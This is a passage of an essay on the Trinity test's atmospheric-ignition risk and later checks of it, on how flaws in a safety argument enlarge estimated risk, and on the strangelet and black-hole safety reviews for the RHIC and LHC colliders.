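| Chance of ignition | Expected deaths among people alive in 1945 | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 10 billion |
| 3 in a million | 6,900 | 30 million |
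| 1 in a billion | 2.3 | 10,000 |

At the highest estimates of the number of future people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe means an expected loss of 10⁴⁵ lives, and it is hard to imagine a benefit that could outweigh that. One can reasonably doubt whether never being born is a loss comparable to dying, or whether anyone can estimate the number of future people. But giving them even a little weight makes a three-in-a-million chance look much less acceptable. The physicist Adrian Kent has since argued for far stricter limits.

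### What could justify the risk?

Saunders first suggested that the benefits of a dangerous action should exceed its risks by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold. A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected with the example of two rival AI projects, one with an 8 per cent chance of disaster and the other with 50 per cent. A tenfold rule would stop the safer project and leave the more dangerous one without a rival. In reply, Saunders dropped the tenfold margin for extinction risks and suggested looking instead for something like a 95 per cent chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias.

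The objection applies even more strongly to atmospheric ignition in 1942, because nitrogen would behave the same way whoever built the bomb. If Germany was going to explode one anyway, abandoning the American project would not have protected the atmosphere. Compton and Oppenheimer's decision to press on is easy to defend, because the American bomb added little to the danger and losing the race to Hitler would have been dreadful.

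By July 1945 most of this justification had gone. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, an online thought experiment, casts the reader as a senior project scientist in April 1945 who has influence with President Truman. Germany is collapsing, Japan will eventually lose with or without the bomb, and a colleague points out that the test might ignite the air. The real scientists had answered the ignition question long before April. But they seem not to have asked another question that the scenario raises: how much was an atomic explosion worth once there was no German bomb to beat?

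Ending the war with Japan sooner was worth a great deal. The battle of Okinawa, which ended in June, had killed well over 100,000 people in less than three months. If only people then alive count, ending such a war even a month earlier would have justified 6,900 expected deaths. But the bombs killed at least 150,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Nautilus, and historians still disagree about how much they shortened the war.

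If we count ten trillion future people, a three-in-a-million risk amounts to 30 million expected deaths, which is more than the number of lives a shorter war with Japan could plausibly have saved. Compton's threshold is therefore defensible for July 1945 only if one gives future generations very little weight. The test is much easier to defend than the threshold, because the physicists who had done the calculation probably thought the risk was far below three in a million.

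If the Army had cancelled Trinity and then dropped the bomb untested, the risk would have remained. To avoid it, the project would have had to hold back every bomb until the physicists were more certain. In 1942, waiting might have let Germany build a bomb first. After Germany's defeat, no other country was close to having one, so waiting would have given the physicists time to check the argument before anyone relied on it.

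Saunders thinks that people who join a race to build something dangerous should write down beforehand what would make them stop. He says he would have wanted to stop once Hitler was no longer likely to get the bomb, and he hopes he would have resigned as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did. Even without stopping, the project could have improved its safety argument by having two or three outside theorists go through Konopinski and Teller's calculation. They could probably have done this in the ten weeks between Germany's surrender and Trinity without delaying the test.

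## Was the argument right, and for the right reasons?

Governments have exploded more than 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, a few of them over a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity bomb, and the air has never ignited. The wartime physicists' conclusion was therefore right, but a bad argument can lead to a right conclusion. In 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse or simulated the reaction on a computer. Other physicists did both over the next few decades.

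### Bridgman's objection and Bethe's answer

Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe in early 1946 that even the best human intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might ..." when people push far into new territory. He was worried about the coming underwater test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and about the reputation of science, but his objection applies to any argument that rules out only the dangers someone has thought of.

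Bethe published his article, "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", on 15 March, two days after Norris Bradbury forwarded Bridgman's letter to Groves. Much of the article reads like a reply to Bridgman, though it doesn't name him. Bethe denied that conditions in the water around a bomb would be unfamiliar to physicists. The water would reach about 1 million degrees, and at that temperature nuclei collide with less energy than physicists normally gave them in the laboratory.

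Many scientists had asked Bethe how stars can keep a nuclear reaction going if water can't. He explained that the Sun's temperature falls very gradually from the centre to the surface, so radiation leaks out slowly and the centre stays hot. A bomb would heat a small bubble surrounded by cold water, and the radiation would escape almost at once. The Sun's reactions are also extremely slow. At 1 million degrees the most likely reaction in water is between two protons, but it requires one of them to turn into a neutron during the collision, which almost never happens. Even at 20 million degrees this reaction would take several billion years to use up the hydrogen, too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁷. Bethe added that even pure deuterium would fall far short of a chain reaction at that temperature.

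Bridgman's question was more reasonable than Bethe's confident answer suggests. Water is about 800 times as dense as air, so fast particles travel only about 1/800 as far in it before stopping, and a bomb would have to heat a much smaller mass. By LA-602's arithmetic, the energy required falls with the square of the density, or by a factor of more than 600,000. Trinity's energy was roughly 100 million times too small to ignite air. In a liquid as dense as water and as reactive as LA-602 assumed nitrogen to be, it would have been only about 150 times too small.

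The sea was therefore safe mainly because of what it is made of. Wiescher explains that a proton and an ordinary oxygen nucleus release little energy when they fuse and have an extremely low cross section. Two oxygen nuclei repel each other even more strongly than two nitrogen nuclei do. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the Bikini tests, assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water, blow out the bottom of the sea or "destroy gravity". The underwater bomb exploded on 25 July 1946 and did none of these things.

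### Measuring the nitrogen reaction

In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, which made better measurements more urgent. Much of the experimental work took place at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to a Y-12 history column, Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who arrived that August, built a particle accelerator inside the magnet of an old uranium separator. He removed three electrons from each nitrogen atom before accelerating it, because a magnet of a given size can bring more highly charged atoms to higher energies. He and Harry Reynolds measured the nitrogen cross section and concluded that it was too small for atmospheric ignition to be a credible threat.

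Accounts differ on whether Zucker knew what the measurement was for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, he recalled that for security reasons he and his colleagues were "not directly told". The Y-12 column presents ignition as the problem the laboratory asked him to address, and an earlier Y-12 column shows that Zucker himself supplied the recollections. Both accounts could be true if he guessed the purpose or learned it later. Not knowing the purpose would have made him less likely to lean towards the answer his employer hoped for.

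Some of the work appeared in the open literature. Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953), in *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, bombarded targets with nitrogen for up to half an hour, then put each target under a Geiger counter and identified the products by how fast their radioactivity faded. The nitrogen nuclei had an average energy of 19 MeV. When a moving nucleus hits a stationary one of the same mass, only half of its energy is available for a reaction, so a typical collision with a nitrogen nucleus had about 9.5 MeV available, just above the Coulomb barrier.

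This paper could not have settled the question by itself. Reynolds and colleagues reported each product's yield only relative to a reaction in carbon, without giving cross sections in barns. Their tantalum nitride target also contained some carbon and oxygen. More importantly, their method detected only radioactive products, so it could not detect the most feared reaction, which makes magnesium-24 and an alpha particle, both stable. Wiescher and Langanke write that the Oak Ridge measurements put the fusion probability below the geometric estimate of 2 barns, but don't say how far below.

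Batzel cites more informative measurements, made in 1974, of the reactions that emit alpha particles, protons or deuterium nuclei at energies near the barrier. As the energy fell, the cross section shrank in good agreement with Gamow's theory. *Reaction Cross-Sections for N-14 + N-14* (Kolata and DeYoung, 1982) reports the yields of eleven products at collision energies from 7 to 25 MeV. The total fusion cross section appeared to level off at a lower energy, and at a lower value, than earlier work on similar nuclei had suggested.

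Modern measurements suggest that the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, half of what LA-602 assumed. This would raise LA-602's lowest safety factor from 1.6 to at least 3.2. Wiescher's judgement that Teller's estimate was crude but "most likely provided a reliable upper limit" therefore seems fair. (He also writes that Zucker confirmed the estimate as correct, which is true only if one reads it as an upper limit.)

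The agreement with Gamow's theory is more important than the exact cross section, because everything in LA-602 depends on the reaction becoming very rare at lower energies. Experimenters can follow this decline only part of the way before the reaction becomes too rare to detect. Physicists still have to extrapolate to the temperatures that a bomb produces in air, but they can check the extrapolation against the stars, as Bethe did in 1946. Batzel points out that nobody has seen any sign in the stars of an unexpectedly large cross section.

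### Trying to make the air burn on a computer

In 1975 Horace Dudley called for a modern calculation, and physicists at Livermore carried one out. Batzel describes the assumptions they used to exaggerate the danger. For collisions above the Coulomb barrier, they set the nitrogen cross section at five times its geometric value. Below the barrier they held it at 1 barn down to 5 thousand electronvolts, where Gamow's theory puts the chance of tunnelling below one in 10⁷⁰⁰. They then modelled the release of 375 megatons, nearly 19,000 times the energy of Trinity, in a small fraction of a microsecond. In the calculation, radiation quickly cooled the air, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

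Both of LA-602's main arguments depend on the Coulomb barrier. The Livermore physicists calculated that the air would not burn even with most of that barrier removed, which is probably the most reassuring of the later results.

Batzel also discussed a possible example of the "less simple mode of burning" that LA-602 could not rule out. In 1974 the physicist J. R. McNally had proposed a chain in which fast particles from one reaction directly cause the next, much as neutrons do in uranium. In two of its steps, alpha particles strike nitrogen and a rare form of oxygen. Experimenters had measured both reactions and found no cross-section peak above a quarter of a barn. That limit is twice the peak value LA-602 had used for such secondary reactions, but less than a tenth of what a chain would need. The particles would also slow down too quickly, and other reactions would absorb them. Livermore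 ran a separate calculation without the usual assumption that the particles share energy as in an ordinary hot gas, and again found no runaway reaction.

The Livermore physicists' calculation for the sea assumed more than 100 times the real amount of deuterium and a 500-megaton bomb that weighed nothing. Fusion added 0.006 per cent to the bomb's energy, or about 30 kilotons. Deuterium nuclei collide at a rate proportional to the square of their concentration, so with the real amount the extra energy would have been about 20,000 times smaller, or a ton or two of TNT. Fusion did not spread even through pure heavy water.

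Livermore had a stake in the outcome of its review. It designed nuclear weapons, and it was answering a public critic at the request of the government agency that funded it. But two of its physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, later published a detailed analysis in an academic journal, where anyone could check it.

In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) worked out what conditions an atmosphere or ocean must meet for a flat wave of fusion to travel through it indefinitely, rather than choosing a bomb and asking whether the reaction would spread. They considered two kinds of wave. In one, the matter and the radiation are at about the same temperature, as they would be in a region large enough to trap its own radiation. In the other, the matter is much hotter than the radiation passing through it, as in the transparent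 air of LA-602. They also calculated how much chain reactions could contribute. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain such a wave "under any circumstances".

The ocean comes closer to igniting than the air does. Weaver and Wood found that it could burn if it contained about twenty times as much deuterium as it does, one hydrogen atom in 300 instead of one in 6,000, and if something released 20 million megatons to start the reaction, an amount of energy they called "fantastic". That is about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, and a bomb that produced it would have to burn more than 200,000 tonnes of deuterium. This diluted fuel would burn when pure heavy water failed to in the earlier calculation because the trigger is 40,000 times larger than the one in that calculation and would heat a region big enough to hold in much of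 its radiation.

Weaver and Wood's result covers bombs of any size. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had come close to showing this, but no one published a convincing demonstration for another 33 years.

### What the wartime physicists left out

Wiescher and Langanke point out that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not consider the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. It cannot sustain a chain reaction, so the omission made no difference to ignition. But by the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air, and plants and animals have been absorbing it ever since. An analysis of one global danger can therefore miss a smaller global effect of the same explosion.

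LA-602 also treated hot air as transparent, whereas the real Trinity fireball was opaque at first. According to Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), ignition would have been most likely during this early stage, which lasted a few milliseconds. Assuming transparency is reasonable for the energetic radiation from air at billions of degrees, but wrong for air at the few million degrees a bomb produces. The mistake was harmless because nitrogen hardly reacts at those temperatures. Weaver and Wood later covered the opaque case explicitly.

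According to a more alarming story online, an article from the 1980s showed that some of the cross sections the physicists probably used were wrong by a factor of a thousand, although their stated uncertainties were under 30 per cent. In this story, the physicists were safe only because the true values happened to be lower. The person who tells it heard it from a tutor, gives no reference and advises readers to put almost no weight on it. No such article has come to light.

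The story also doesn't fit the nitrogen calculation, which used an upper limit for the cross section rather than a measured value with a 30 per cent uncertainty. At the temperatures of a real fireball, even an error of a factor of a thousand would have been harmless. The tutor may have been thinking of another reaction, though not the deuterium-tritium reaction, whose cross section turned out to be larger than the physicists expected.

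### Two mistakes about fusion

The same physicists and their successors made serious mistakes about hydrogen bombs. In 1942 they believed deuterium would be easy to ignite because they underestimated how fast the hot fuel would lose energy to radiation. Bethe raised this problem that summer, but work on the design continued for years. Long calculations, first by hand and then by computer, finally convinced most people at Los Alamos in 1950 that the design would fail.

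In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the solution, which was to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fuel before igniting it. Compression packs more fuel into a given volume without increasing the amount of radiation the volume can hold at a given temperature. If liquid deuterium is too hard to ignite without compression, ordinary air is a hopeless fuel, because it is less than a hundredth as dense and its nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly at any given distance.

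The 1942 mistake therefore exaggerated the danger, and correcting it made atmospheric ignition look even less likely. But mistakes of this kind may not always err on the safe side. LA-602's more careful treatment of the electrons seems to have reduced the safety margin. The deuterium mistake survived for eight years even though the people working on the design badly wanted to know whether it would work, and they had much less reason to keep checking whether the air could ignite.

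The second mistake was in the dangerous direction, because it underestimated an explosion. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Castle Bravo test. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, according to a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*. The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it makes tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute very little. But a sufficiently fast neutron also breaks up lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron. Fallout from the larger explosion reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

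Castle Bravo supports Bridgman's general point. The designers knew that their bomb contained lithium-7 and would produce fast neutrons, but they failed to foresee how the two would react. An overlooked neutron reaction would have been especially worrying in the ignition argument too, because neutrons have no electric charge and the Coulomb barrier does not stop them. The wartime physicists did overlook one, the reaction that makes carbon-14, but it absorbs neutrons instead of multiplying them.

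An error as large as Castle Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have mattered much less to the ignition argument for Trinity than for later bombs. It would have exceeded LA-602's lowest safety factor of 1.6, but made little difference to the margin provided by the bomb's small size. That margin shrank as bombs grew. The table assumes, very pessimistically, that all of a bomb's energy goes into heating one of LA-602's two spheres of air to 10 MeV. This takes about 27,000 megatons for the 57-metre sphere and about 50 megatons for the 7-metre sphere.

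| Bomb | Yield | Times too small for the 57-metre sphere | Times too small for the 7-metre sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | 0.02 megatons | 1.4 million | 2,500 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,800 | 3 |
| Tsar Bomba, 1961 | 50 megatons | 540 | 1 |

By the time the Soviet Union exploded the Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever tested, a bomb's size no longer ruled out ignition in the most pessimistic case. The air was still not close to igniting. The bomb weighed about 27 tonnes, some 16 times as much as the air in a 7-metre sphere, so it could not have put all its energy into that air. But being sure of safety beforehand meant relying on the energy balance and the nitrogen measurements available by then. Bethe was therefore right in 1946 to insist on a new study for each improved bomb.

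### Why survival proves so little

Trinity showed that a second bomb of the same size would not have ignited the air either, since the properties of nitrogen are fixed. But our survival doesn't show how sure the physicists were entitled to be beforehand. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that their argument left a 10 per cent risk or none at all. After the test, the probability that it left a 10 per cent risk falls only from 50 per cent to about 47, because a test with a 10 per cent risk still ends safely nine times out of ten.

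Survival is even weaker evidence because only survivors can observe it. *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), by Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes this point about fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth or even a large part of the universe. Some physicists had argued that such catastrophes must be rare because the Earth has survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom replied that observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction. Even if nearly all planets were destroyed early, every observer would find that their own planet had survived. This distortion is called an observer selection effect.

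Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date the Earth formed. If catastrophes that sweep through whole regions of space were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before the destruction arrived. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this and estimates of when other planets formed, they calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such natural catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years. Their limit doesn't apply to Trinity, because an atomic bomb exploding in the air had no natural precedent.

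For atmospheric ignition, one can look instead at how large the safety margin was. If nitrogen had been a real gamble, and people survived only because it happened to be safe, later measurements would have had a fair chance of revealing a near miss. They revealed none, and neither did the Livermore calculation. Nobody at Trinity had those results, but Gamow's theory and the survival of nitrogen in the stars already pointed to a very large margin.

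## How small can a risk be shown to be when the argument itself may be wrong?

Bethe wrote in 1976 that atmospheric ignition was "simply impossible". If the argument behind that conclusion was sound, the risk was zero, but anyone relying on the argument had to allow for the chance that it contained a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed how much this chance can affect the estimate of a risk.

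Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the upright bar means "given that". A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of disaster given that its own argument is sound. Its readers have to estimate the rest.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who finds its argument solid might still see a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is unsound and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is unsound and catastrophe follows is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. The total would still be one in a million if the report had put the risk at zero. Bethe's "impossible" sets the risk at zero only for the case where his argument is sound.

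These probabilities are credences, so they can rise without nitrogen becoming any more dangerous.

The correction matters only when the first term is very small. Ord and colleagues point out that it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent, a negligible change. In general, a mistake could just as well exaggerate the danger as understate it, but when an argument gives a probability close to zero, the true figure can hardly be lower.

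Some claimed probabilities are so low that nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said at a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if his argument had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, that chance would be 10²⁸ times as large as the limit he gave.

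### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually ask whether they have chosen the right model and whether they have put the right numbers into it. Ord and colleagues found this too crude, because it leaves out arithmetical slips and failures of the underlying theory. In their scheme an argument is sound if its theory is adequate, its model is adequate and its calculations are correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation).

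If the theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 1 in 50 chance of being unsound.

For Trinity, the theory included Gamow's account of tunnelling and the physics of bremsstrahlung. The model was the physicists' choice of which reactions to consider, how much air to heat and whether to treat it as transparent. "Adequate" is a weaker condition than "true". For example, LA-602's nitrogen cross section was at least double the true value but still adequate for deciding whether the air would burn.

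The mathematician Richard Hamming encountered this division himself. He recalled that shortly before the first test, a man at Los Alamos asked him to check the arithmetic in a calculation of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming told him the next day that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for the cross sections of oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody could have done experiments at the energies needed. The man replied that he had wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. Hamming's story is one of the few signs that anybody rechecked the numbers so close to the test, and he checked only the arithmetic.

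Ord and colleagues give examples of all three kinds of failure. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. For theory, they cite Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He knew nothing of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. (Geophysicists now think it mattered more that he ignored the slow churning of the Earth's interior, which would make it partly a failure of the model.)

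How often does published science go wrong? The best figures that Ord and colleagues could find come from fields a long way from nuclear physics:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- In hospitals, where a slip can kill, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved the wrong dose.
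- About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding and copying.

They concluded that 1 in 1,000 was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation, but was probably optimistic for a whole argument.

This evidence supports the general point better than it supports any particular number, because the error rate of a hurried nurse is a poor guide to that of Hans Bethe with time to spare. The estimate also depends on what counts as "unsound". If every rounding error counts, a great many arguments are unsound, but the chance of disaster given an unsound argument is tiny, because rounding errors hardly ever matter. If only mistakes that destroy the conclusion count, unsound arguments are much rarer and much more dangerous. Either definition works if it is used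 consistently. Combining an error rate from studies of trivial slips with the chance of disaster given a fatal mistake produces a total that is far too high.

### What three in a million presupposes

If the risk is zero when the argument is sound, the second term is the whole risk and must be below three in a million to meet Compton's threshold. The table shows what that requires.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Highest tolerable chance of disaster if it is |
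|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 33 |

In the summer of 1942 the project had only Bethe's quick calculation, and a cautious outsider might have put the chance that it contained a serious mistake at 1 in 100. By July 1945 Konopinski and Teller had done the longer version, and in two years nobody had found anything wrong with the conclusion, so 1 in 1,000 was perhaps a fair estimate. With that estimate, the risk at Trinity was below three in a million if the chance that such a mistake meant the test would ignite the atmosphere was less than 1 in 330.

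That is fairly easy to believe, because at the temperatures a fission bomb produces in air, the reaction fell so far short of sustaining itself that only a basic mistake in the physics could have mattered. So the total may well have been below Compton's threshold. But this depends on how large an error it would have taken to change the conclusion, which Compton was in no position to judge.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent describes asking Bethe about the threshold through an intermediary in April 2000. Bethe thought that LA-602 was definitive, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". This differs slightly from his position in 1976, when he said that probabilities did not come into it.

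### More than one argument

Rechecking an argument can lower the chance that it contains a slip, but a second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route can reduce the risk much more. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when no argument is sound, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from one in a million to one in a billion.

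Most of this gain disappears if the arguments share an assumption. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something both rely on is false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they were independent. A third argument with the same weakness would hardly help, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared assumption.

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age had this problem. He separately argued that the Sun could have been shining for only some tens of millions of years, and the agreement between the two results made both look stronger. But he didn't know about nuclear energy, so both calculations left out a source of heat. LA-602's two main defences, the energy balance and the size of the bomb, similarly both rely on the Coulomb barrier.

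Ord and colleagues thought that a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, by Mangano and Steven Giddings, handled this well. The study has three layers, each of which assumes that the one before has failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once.
2. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably can't shed their electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then have been making charged black holes in the atmosphere for billions of years, and the Earth would have stopped them and been destroyed long ago if they were dangerous.
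3. If black holes neither evaporate nor keep their charge, those made by cosmic rays could fly straight through the Earth. But they would get stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Any black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would have eaten those stars too, and astronomers can see that the stars have survived.

The third layer doesn't depend on any theory of black hole evaporation, so a mistake in the first layer wouldn't undermine it. This independence strengthens the safety argument more than another proof that black holes evaporate would.

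### Is the second term just guesswork?

Nobody can measure the chance of disaster given that a safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues wrote of the LHC that "we really have very little idea" what the number should be. They calculated how low it would have to be if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the argument was wrong and disaster happened had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster in that case had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without further argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

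A physicist could reply that assuming a higher figure is just as bold. Whether the figure is reasonable depends largely on what counts as "the argument". If it means only the calculation from white dwarfs, the reasons for thinking that black holes evaporate still hold when that calculation fails, and 0.15 per cent looks high. If it means everything physicists know about the subject, its failure would leave them no basis for estimating the probability.

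*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities anyway, and discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and the probabilities used in such decisions are often contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using whatever information they have. I think the argument is even stronger for a safety report, because leaving out the second term amounts to guessing that it is zero.

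The other objection is that the formula would forbid almost everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so a large enough disaster would seem to outweigh any benefit of dropping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* connects this worry with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger describes stakes so enormous that even a tiny chance of them seems to justify handing over a wallet. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel.

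This reply works for pencils but less well for experiments, because people disagree about which mechanisms are plausible, and one that a physicist has described and then refuted is neither clearly plausible nor clearly implausible. Teller had named a specific way for the air to burn, so the risks of testing and not testing did not simply cancel. The reply is still useful, because under the formula extra work is needed only where somebody has a reason to worry about one option more than the other.

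Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own reasoning. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### The collider reviews

The best-documented successors to the Trinity calculation concern the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, shortly before its planned start, a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this was not credible. He then mentioned strangelets, "apparently as an afterthought", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain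 strange quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his letter brought a surge of questions from the press, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

The feared process resembles atmospheric ignition without the Coulomb barrier. A negatively charged strangelet would attract the positively charged nuclei around it instead of repelling them. It would absorb one, release energy, become negative again and absorb another, until it had consumed the Earth.

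Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for this. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. Experts considered each condition unlikely. The four physicists also had evidence from nature, because cosmic rays have been striking the Moon's iron-bearing surface for about five billion years. They estimated 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in that time, against 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years at RHIC, and the Moon is still there. (They described the second number as "almost eighteen orders of magnitude" smaller. Their own figures give a little under seventeen. The slip is harmless, but it is a calculation error in a safety review.)

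Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had noticed a loophole in the argument from the Moon. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at enormous speed, so any strangelet it made would fly off fast and probably break up before it came to rest. RHIC's beams meet head-on, and could leave a strangelet almost standing still. The three, who worked at CERN, therefore looked for head-on collisions in nature:

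1. Cosmic rays occasionally meet each other in space at nearly equal and opposite speeds. If such collisions can make strangelets, some of these will be slow enough to survive.
2. Slow strangelets would collect in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars. If p is the chance that one collision makes a strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶p of them.
3. A strangelet would consume its star, which would probably look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if there were half as many again.
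4. This limits p to less than 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", or for five million years on their most pessimistic assumptions. Kent pointed out that this is a mistake, because if the risk is at its upper limit, one dangerous strangelet is expected in 500 million years, which means about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Dar and colleagues were more careful about ALICE, a later, higher-energy experiment at the LHC. There the same method gave a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller, which limits the risk only to roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and they advised finding a better argument.

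The original Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. Busza and colleagues described the supernova limit as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". At that value, RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime. They also wrote that some of their weaker limits from the Moon left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent estimated that one of these limits allowed a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

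After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues revised the paper. They removed these phrases, wrote that "we do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit", and conceded that on worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They relied instead on the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets, which they had found compelling all along. Kent thought this position defensible, but it was not the one that had reassured the public. As far as he knew, nobody at Brookhaven sought new authorisation based on the revised version, and in October 2002 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

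The table shows the limits for ten years of running, with the revised Brookhaven figures, and each limit multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

| Source and assumption | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, iron collisions at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
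| Busza and colleagues, iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true risk could be zero, and they hold only if the assumptions behind them are true. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and found several ways those assumptions could fail. Gold might make strangelets when iron does not, in which case the Moon's iron would not show that gold collisions are safe. Or strangelets might last for a few seconds or years and then decay. One made in space would then decay long before it reached a star, but one made in a laboratory on Long Island would have time to start consuming the matter around it. Kent did not think this likely, but trusting a limit of one in a billion requires being about that sure of every assumption behind it.

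He also warned against treating the theoretical case and the evidence from nature as independent, because a surprise about strangelets that overturned the theory might also undermine the limits drawn from that evidence. Ord and colleagues point out that the argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the annual risk the argument was meant to establish. They also note that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found and fixed the observer selection problem in its safety case.

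### Kent's limit

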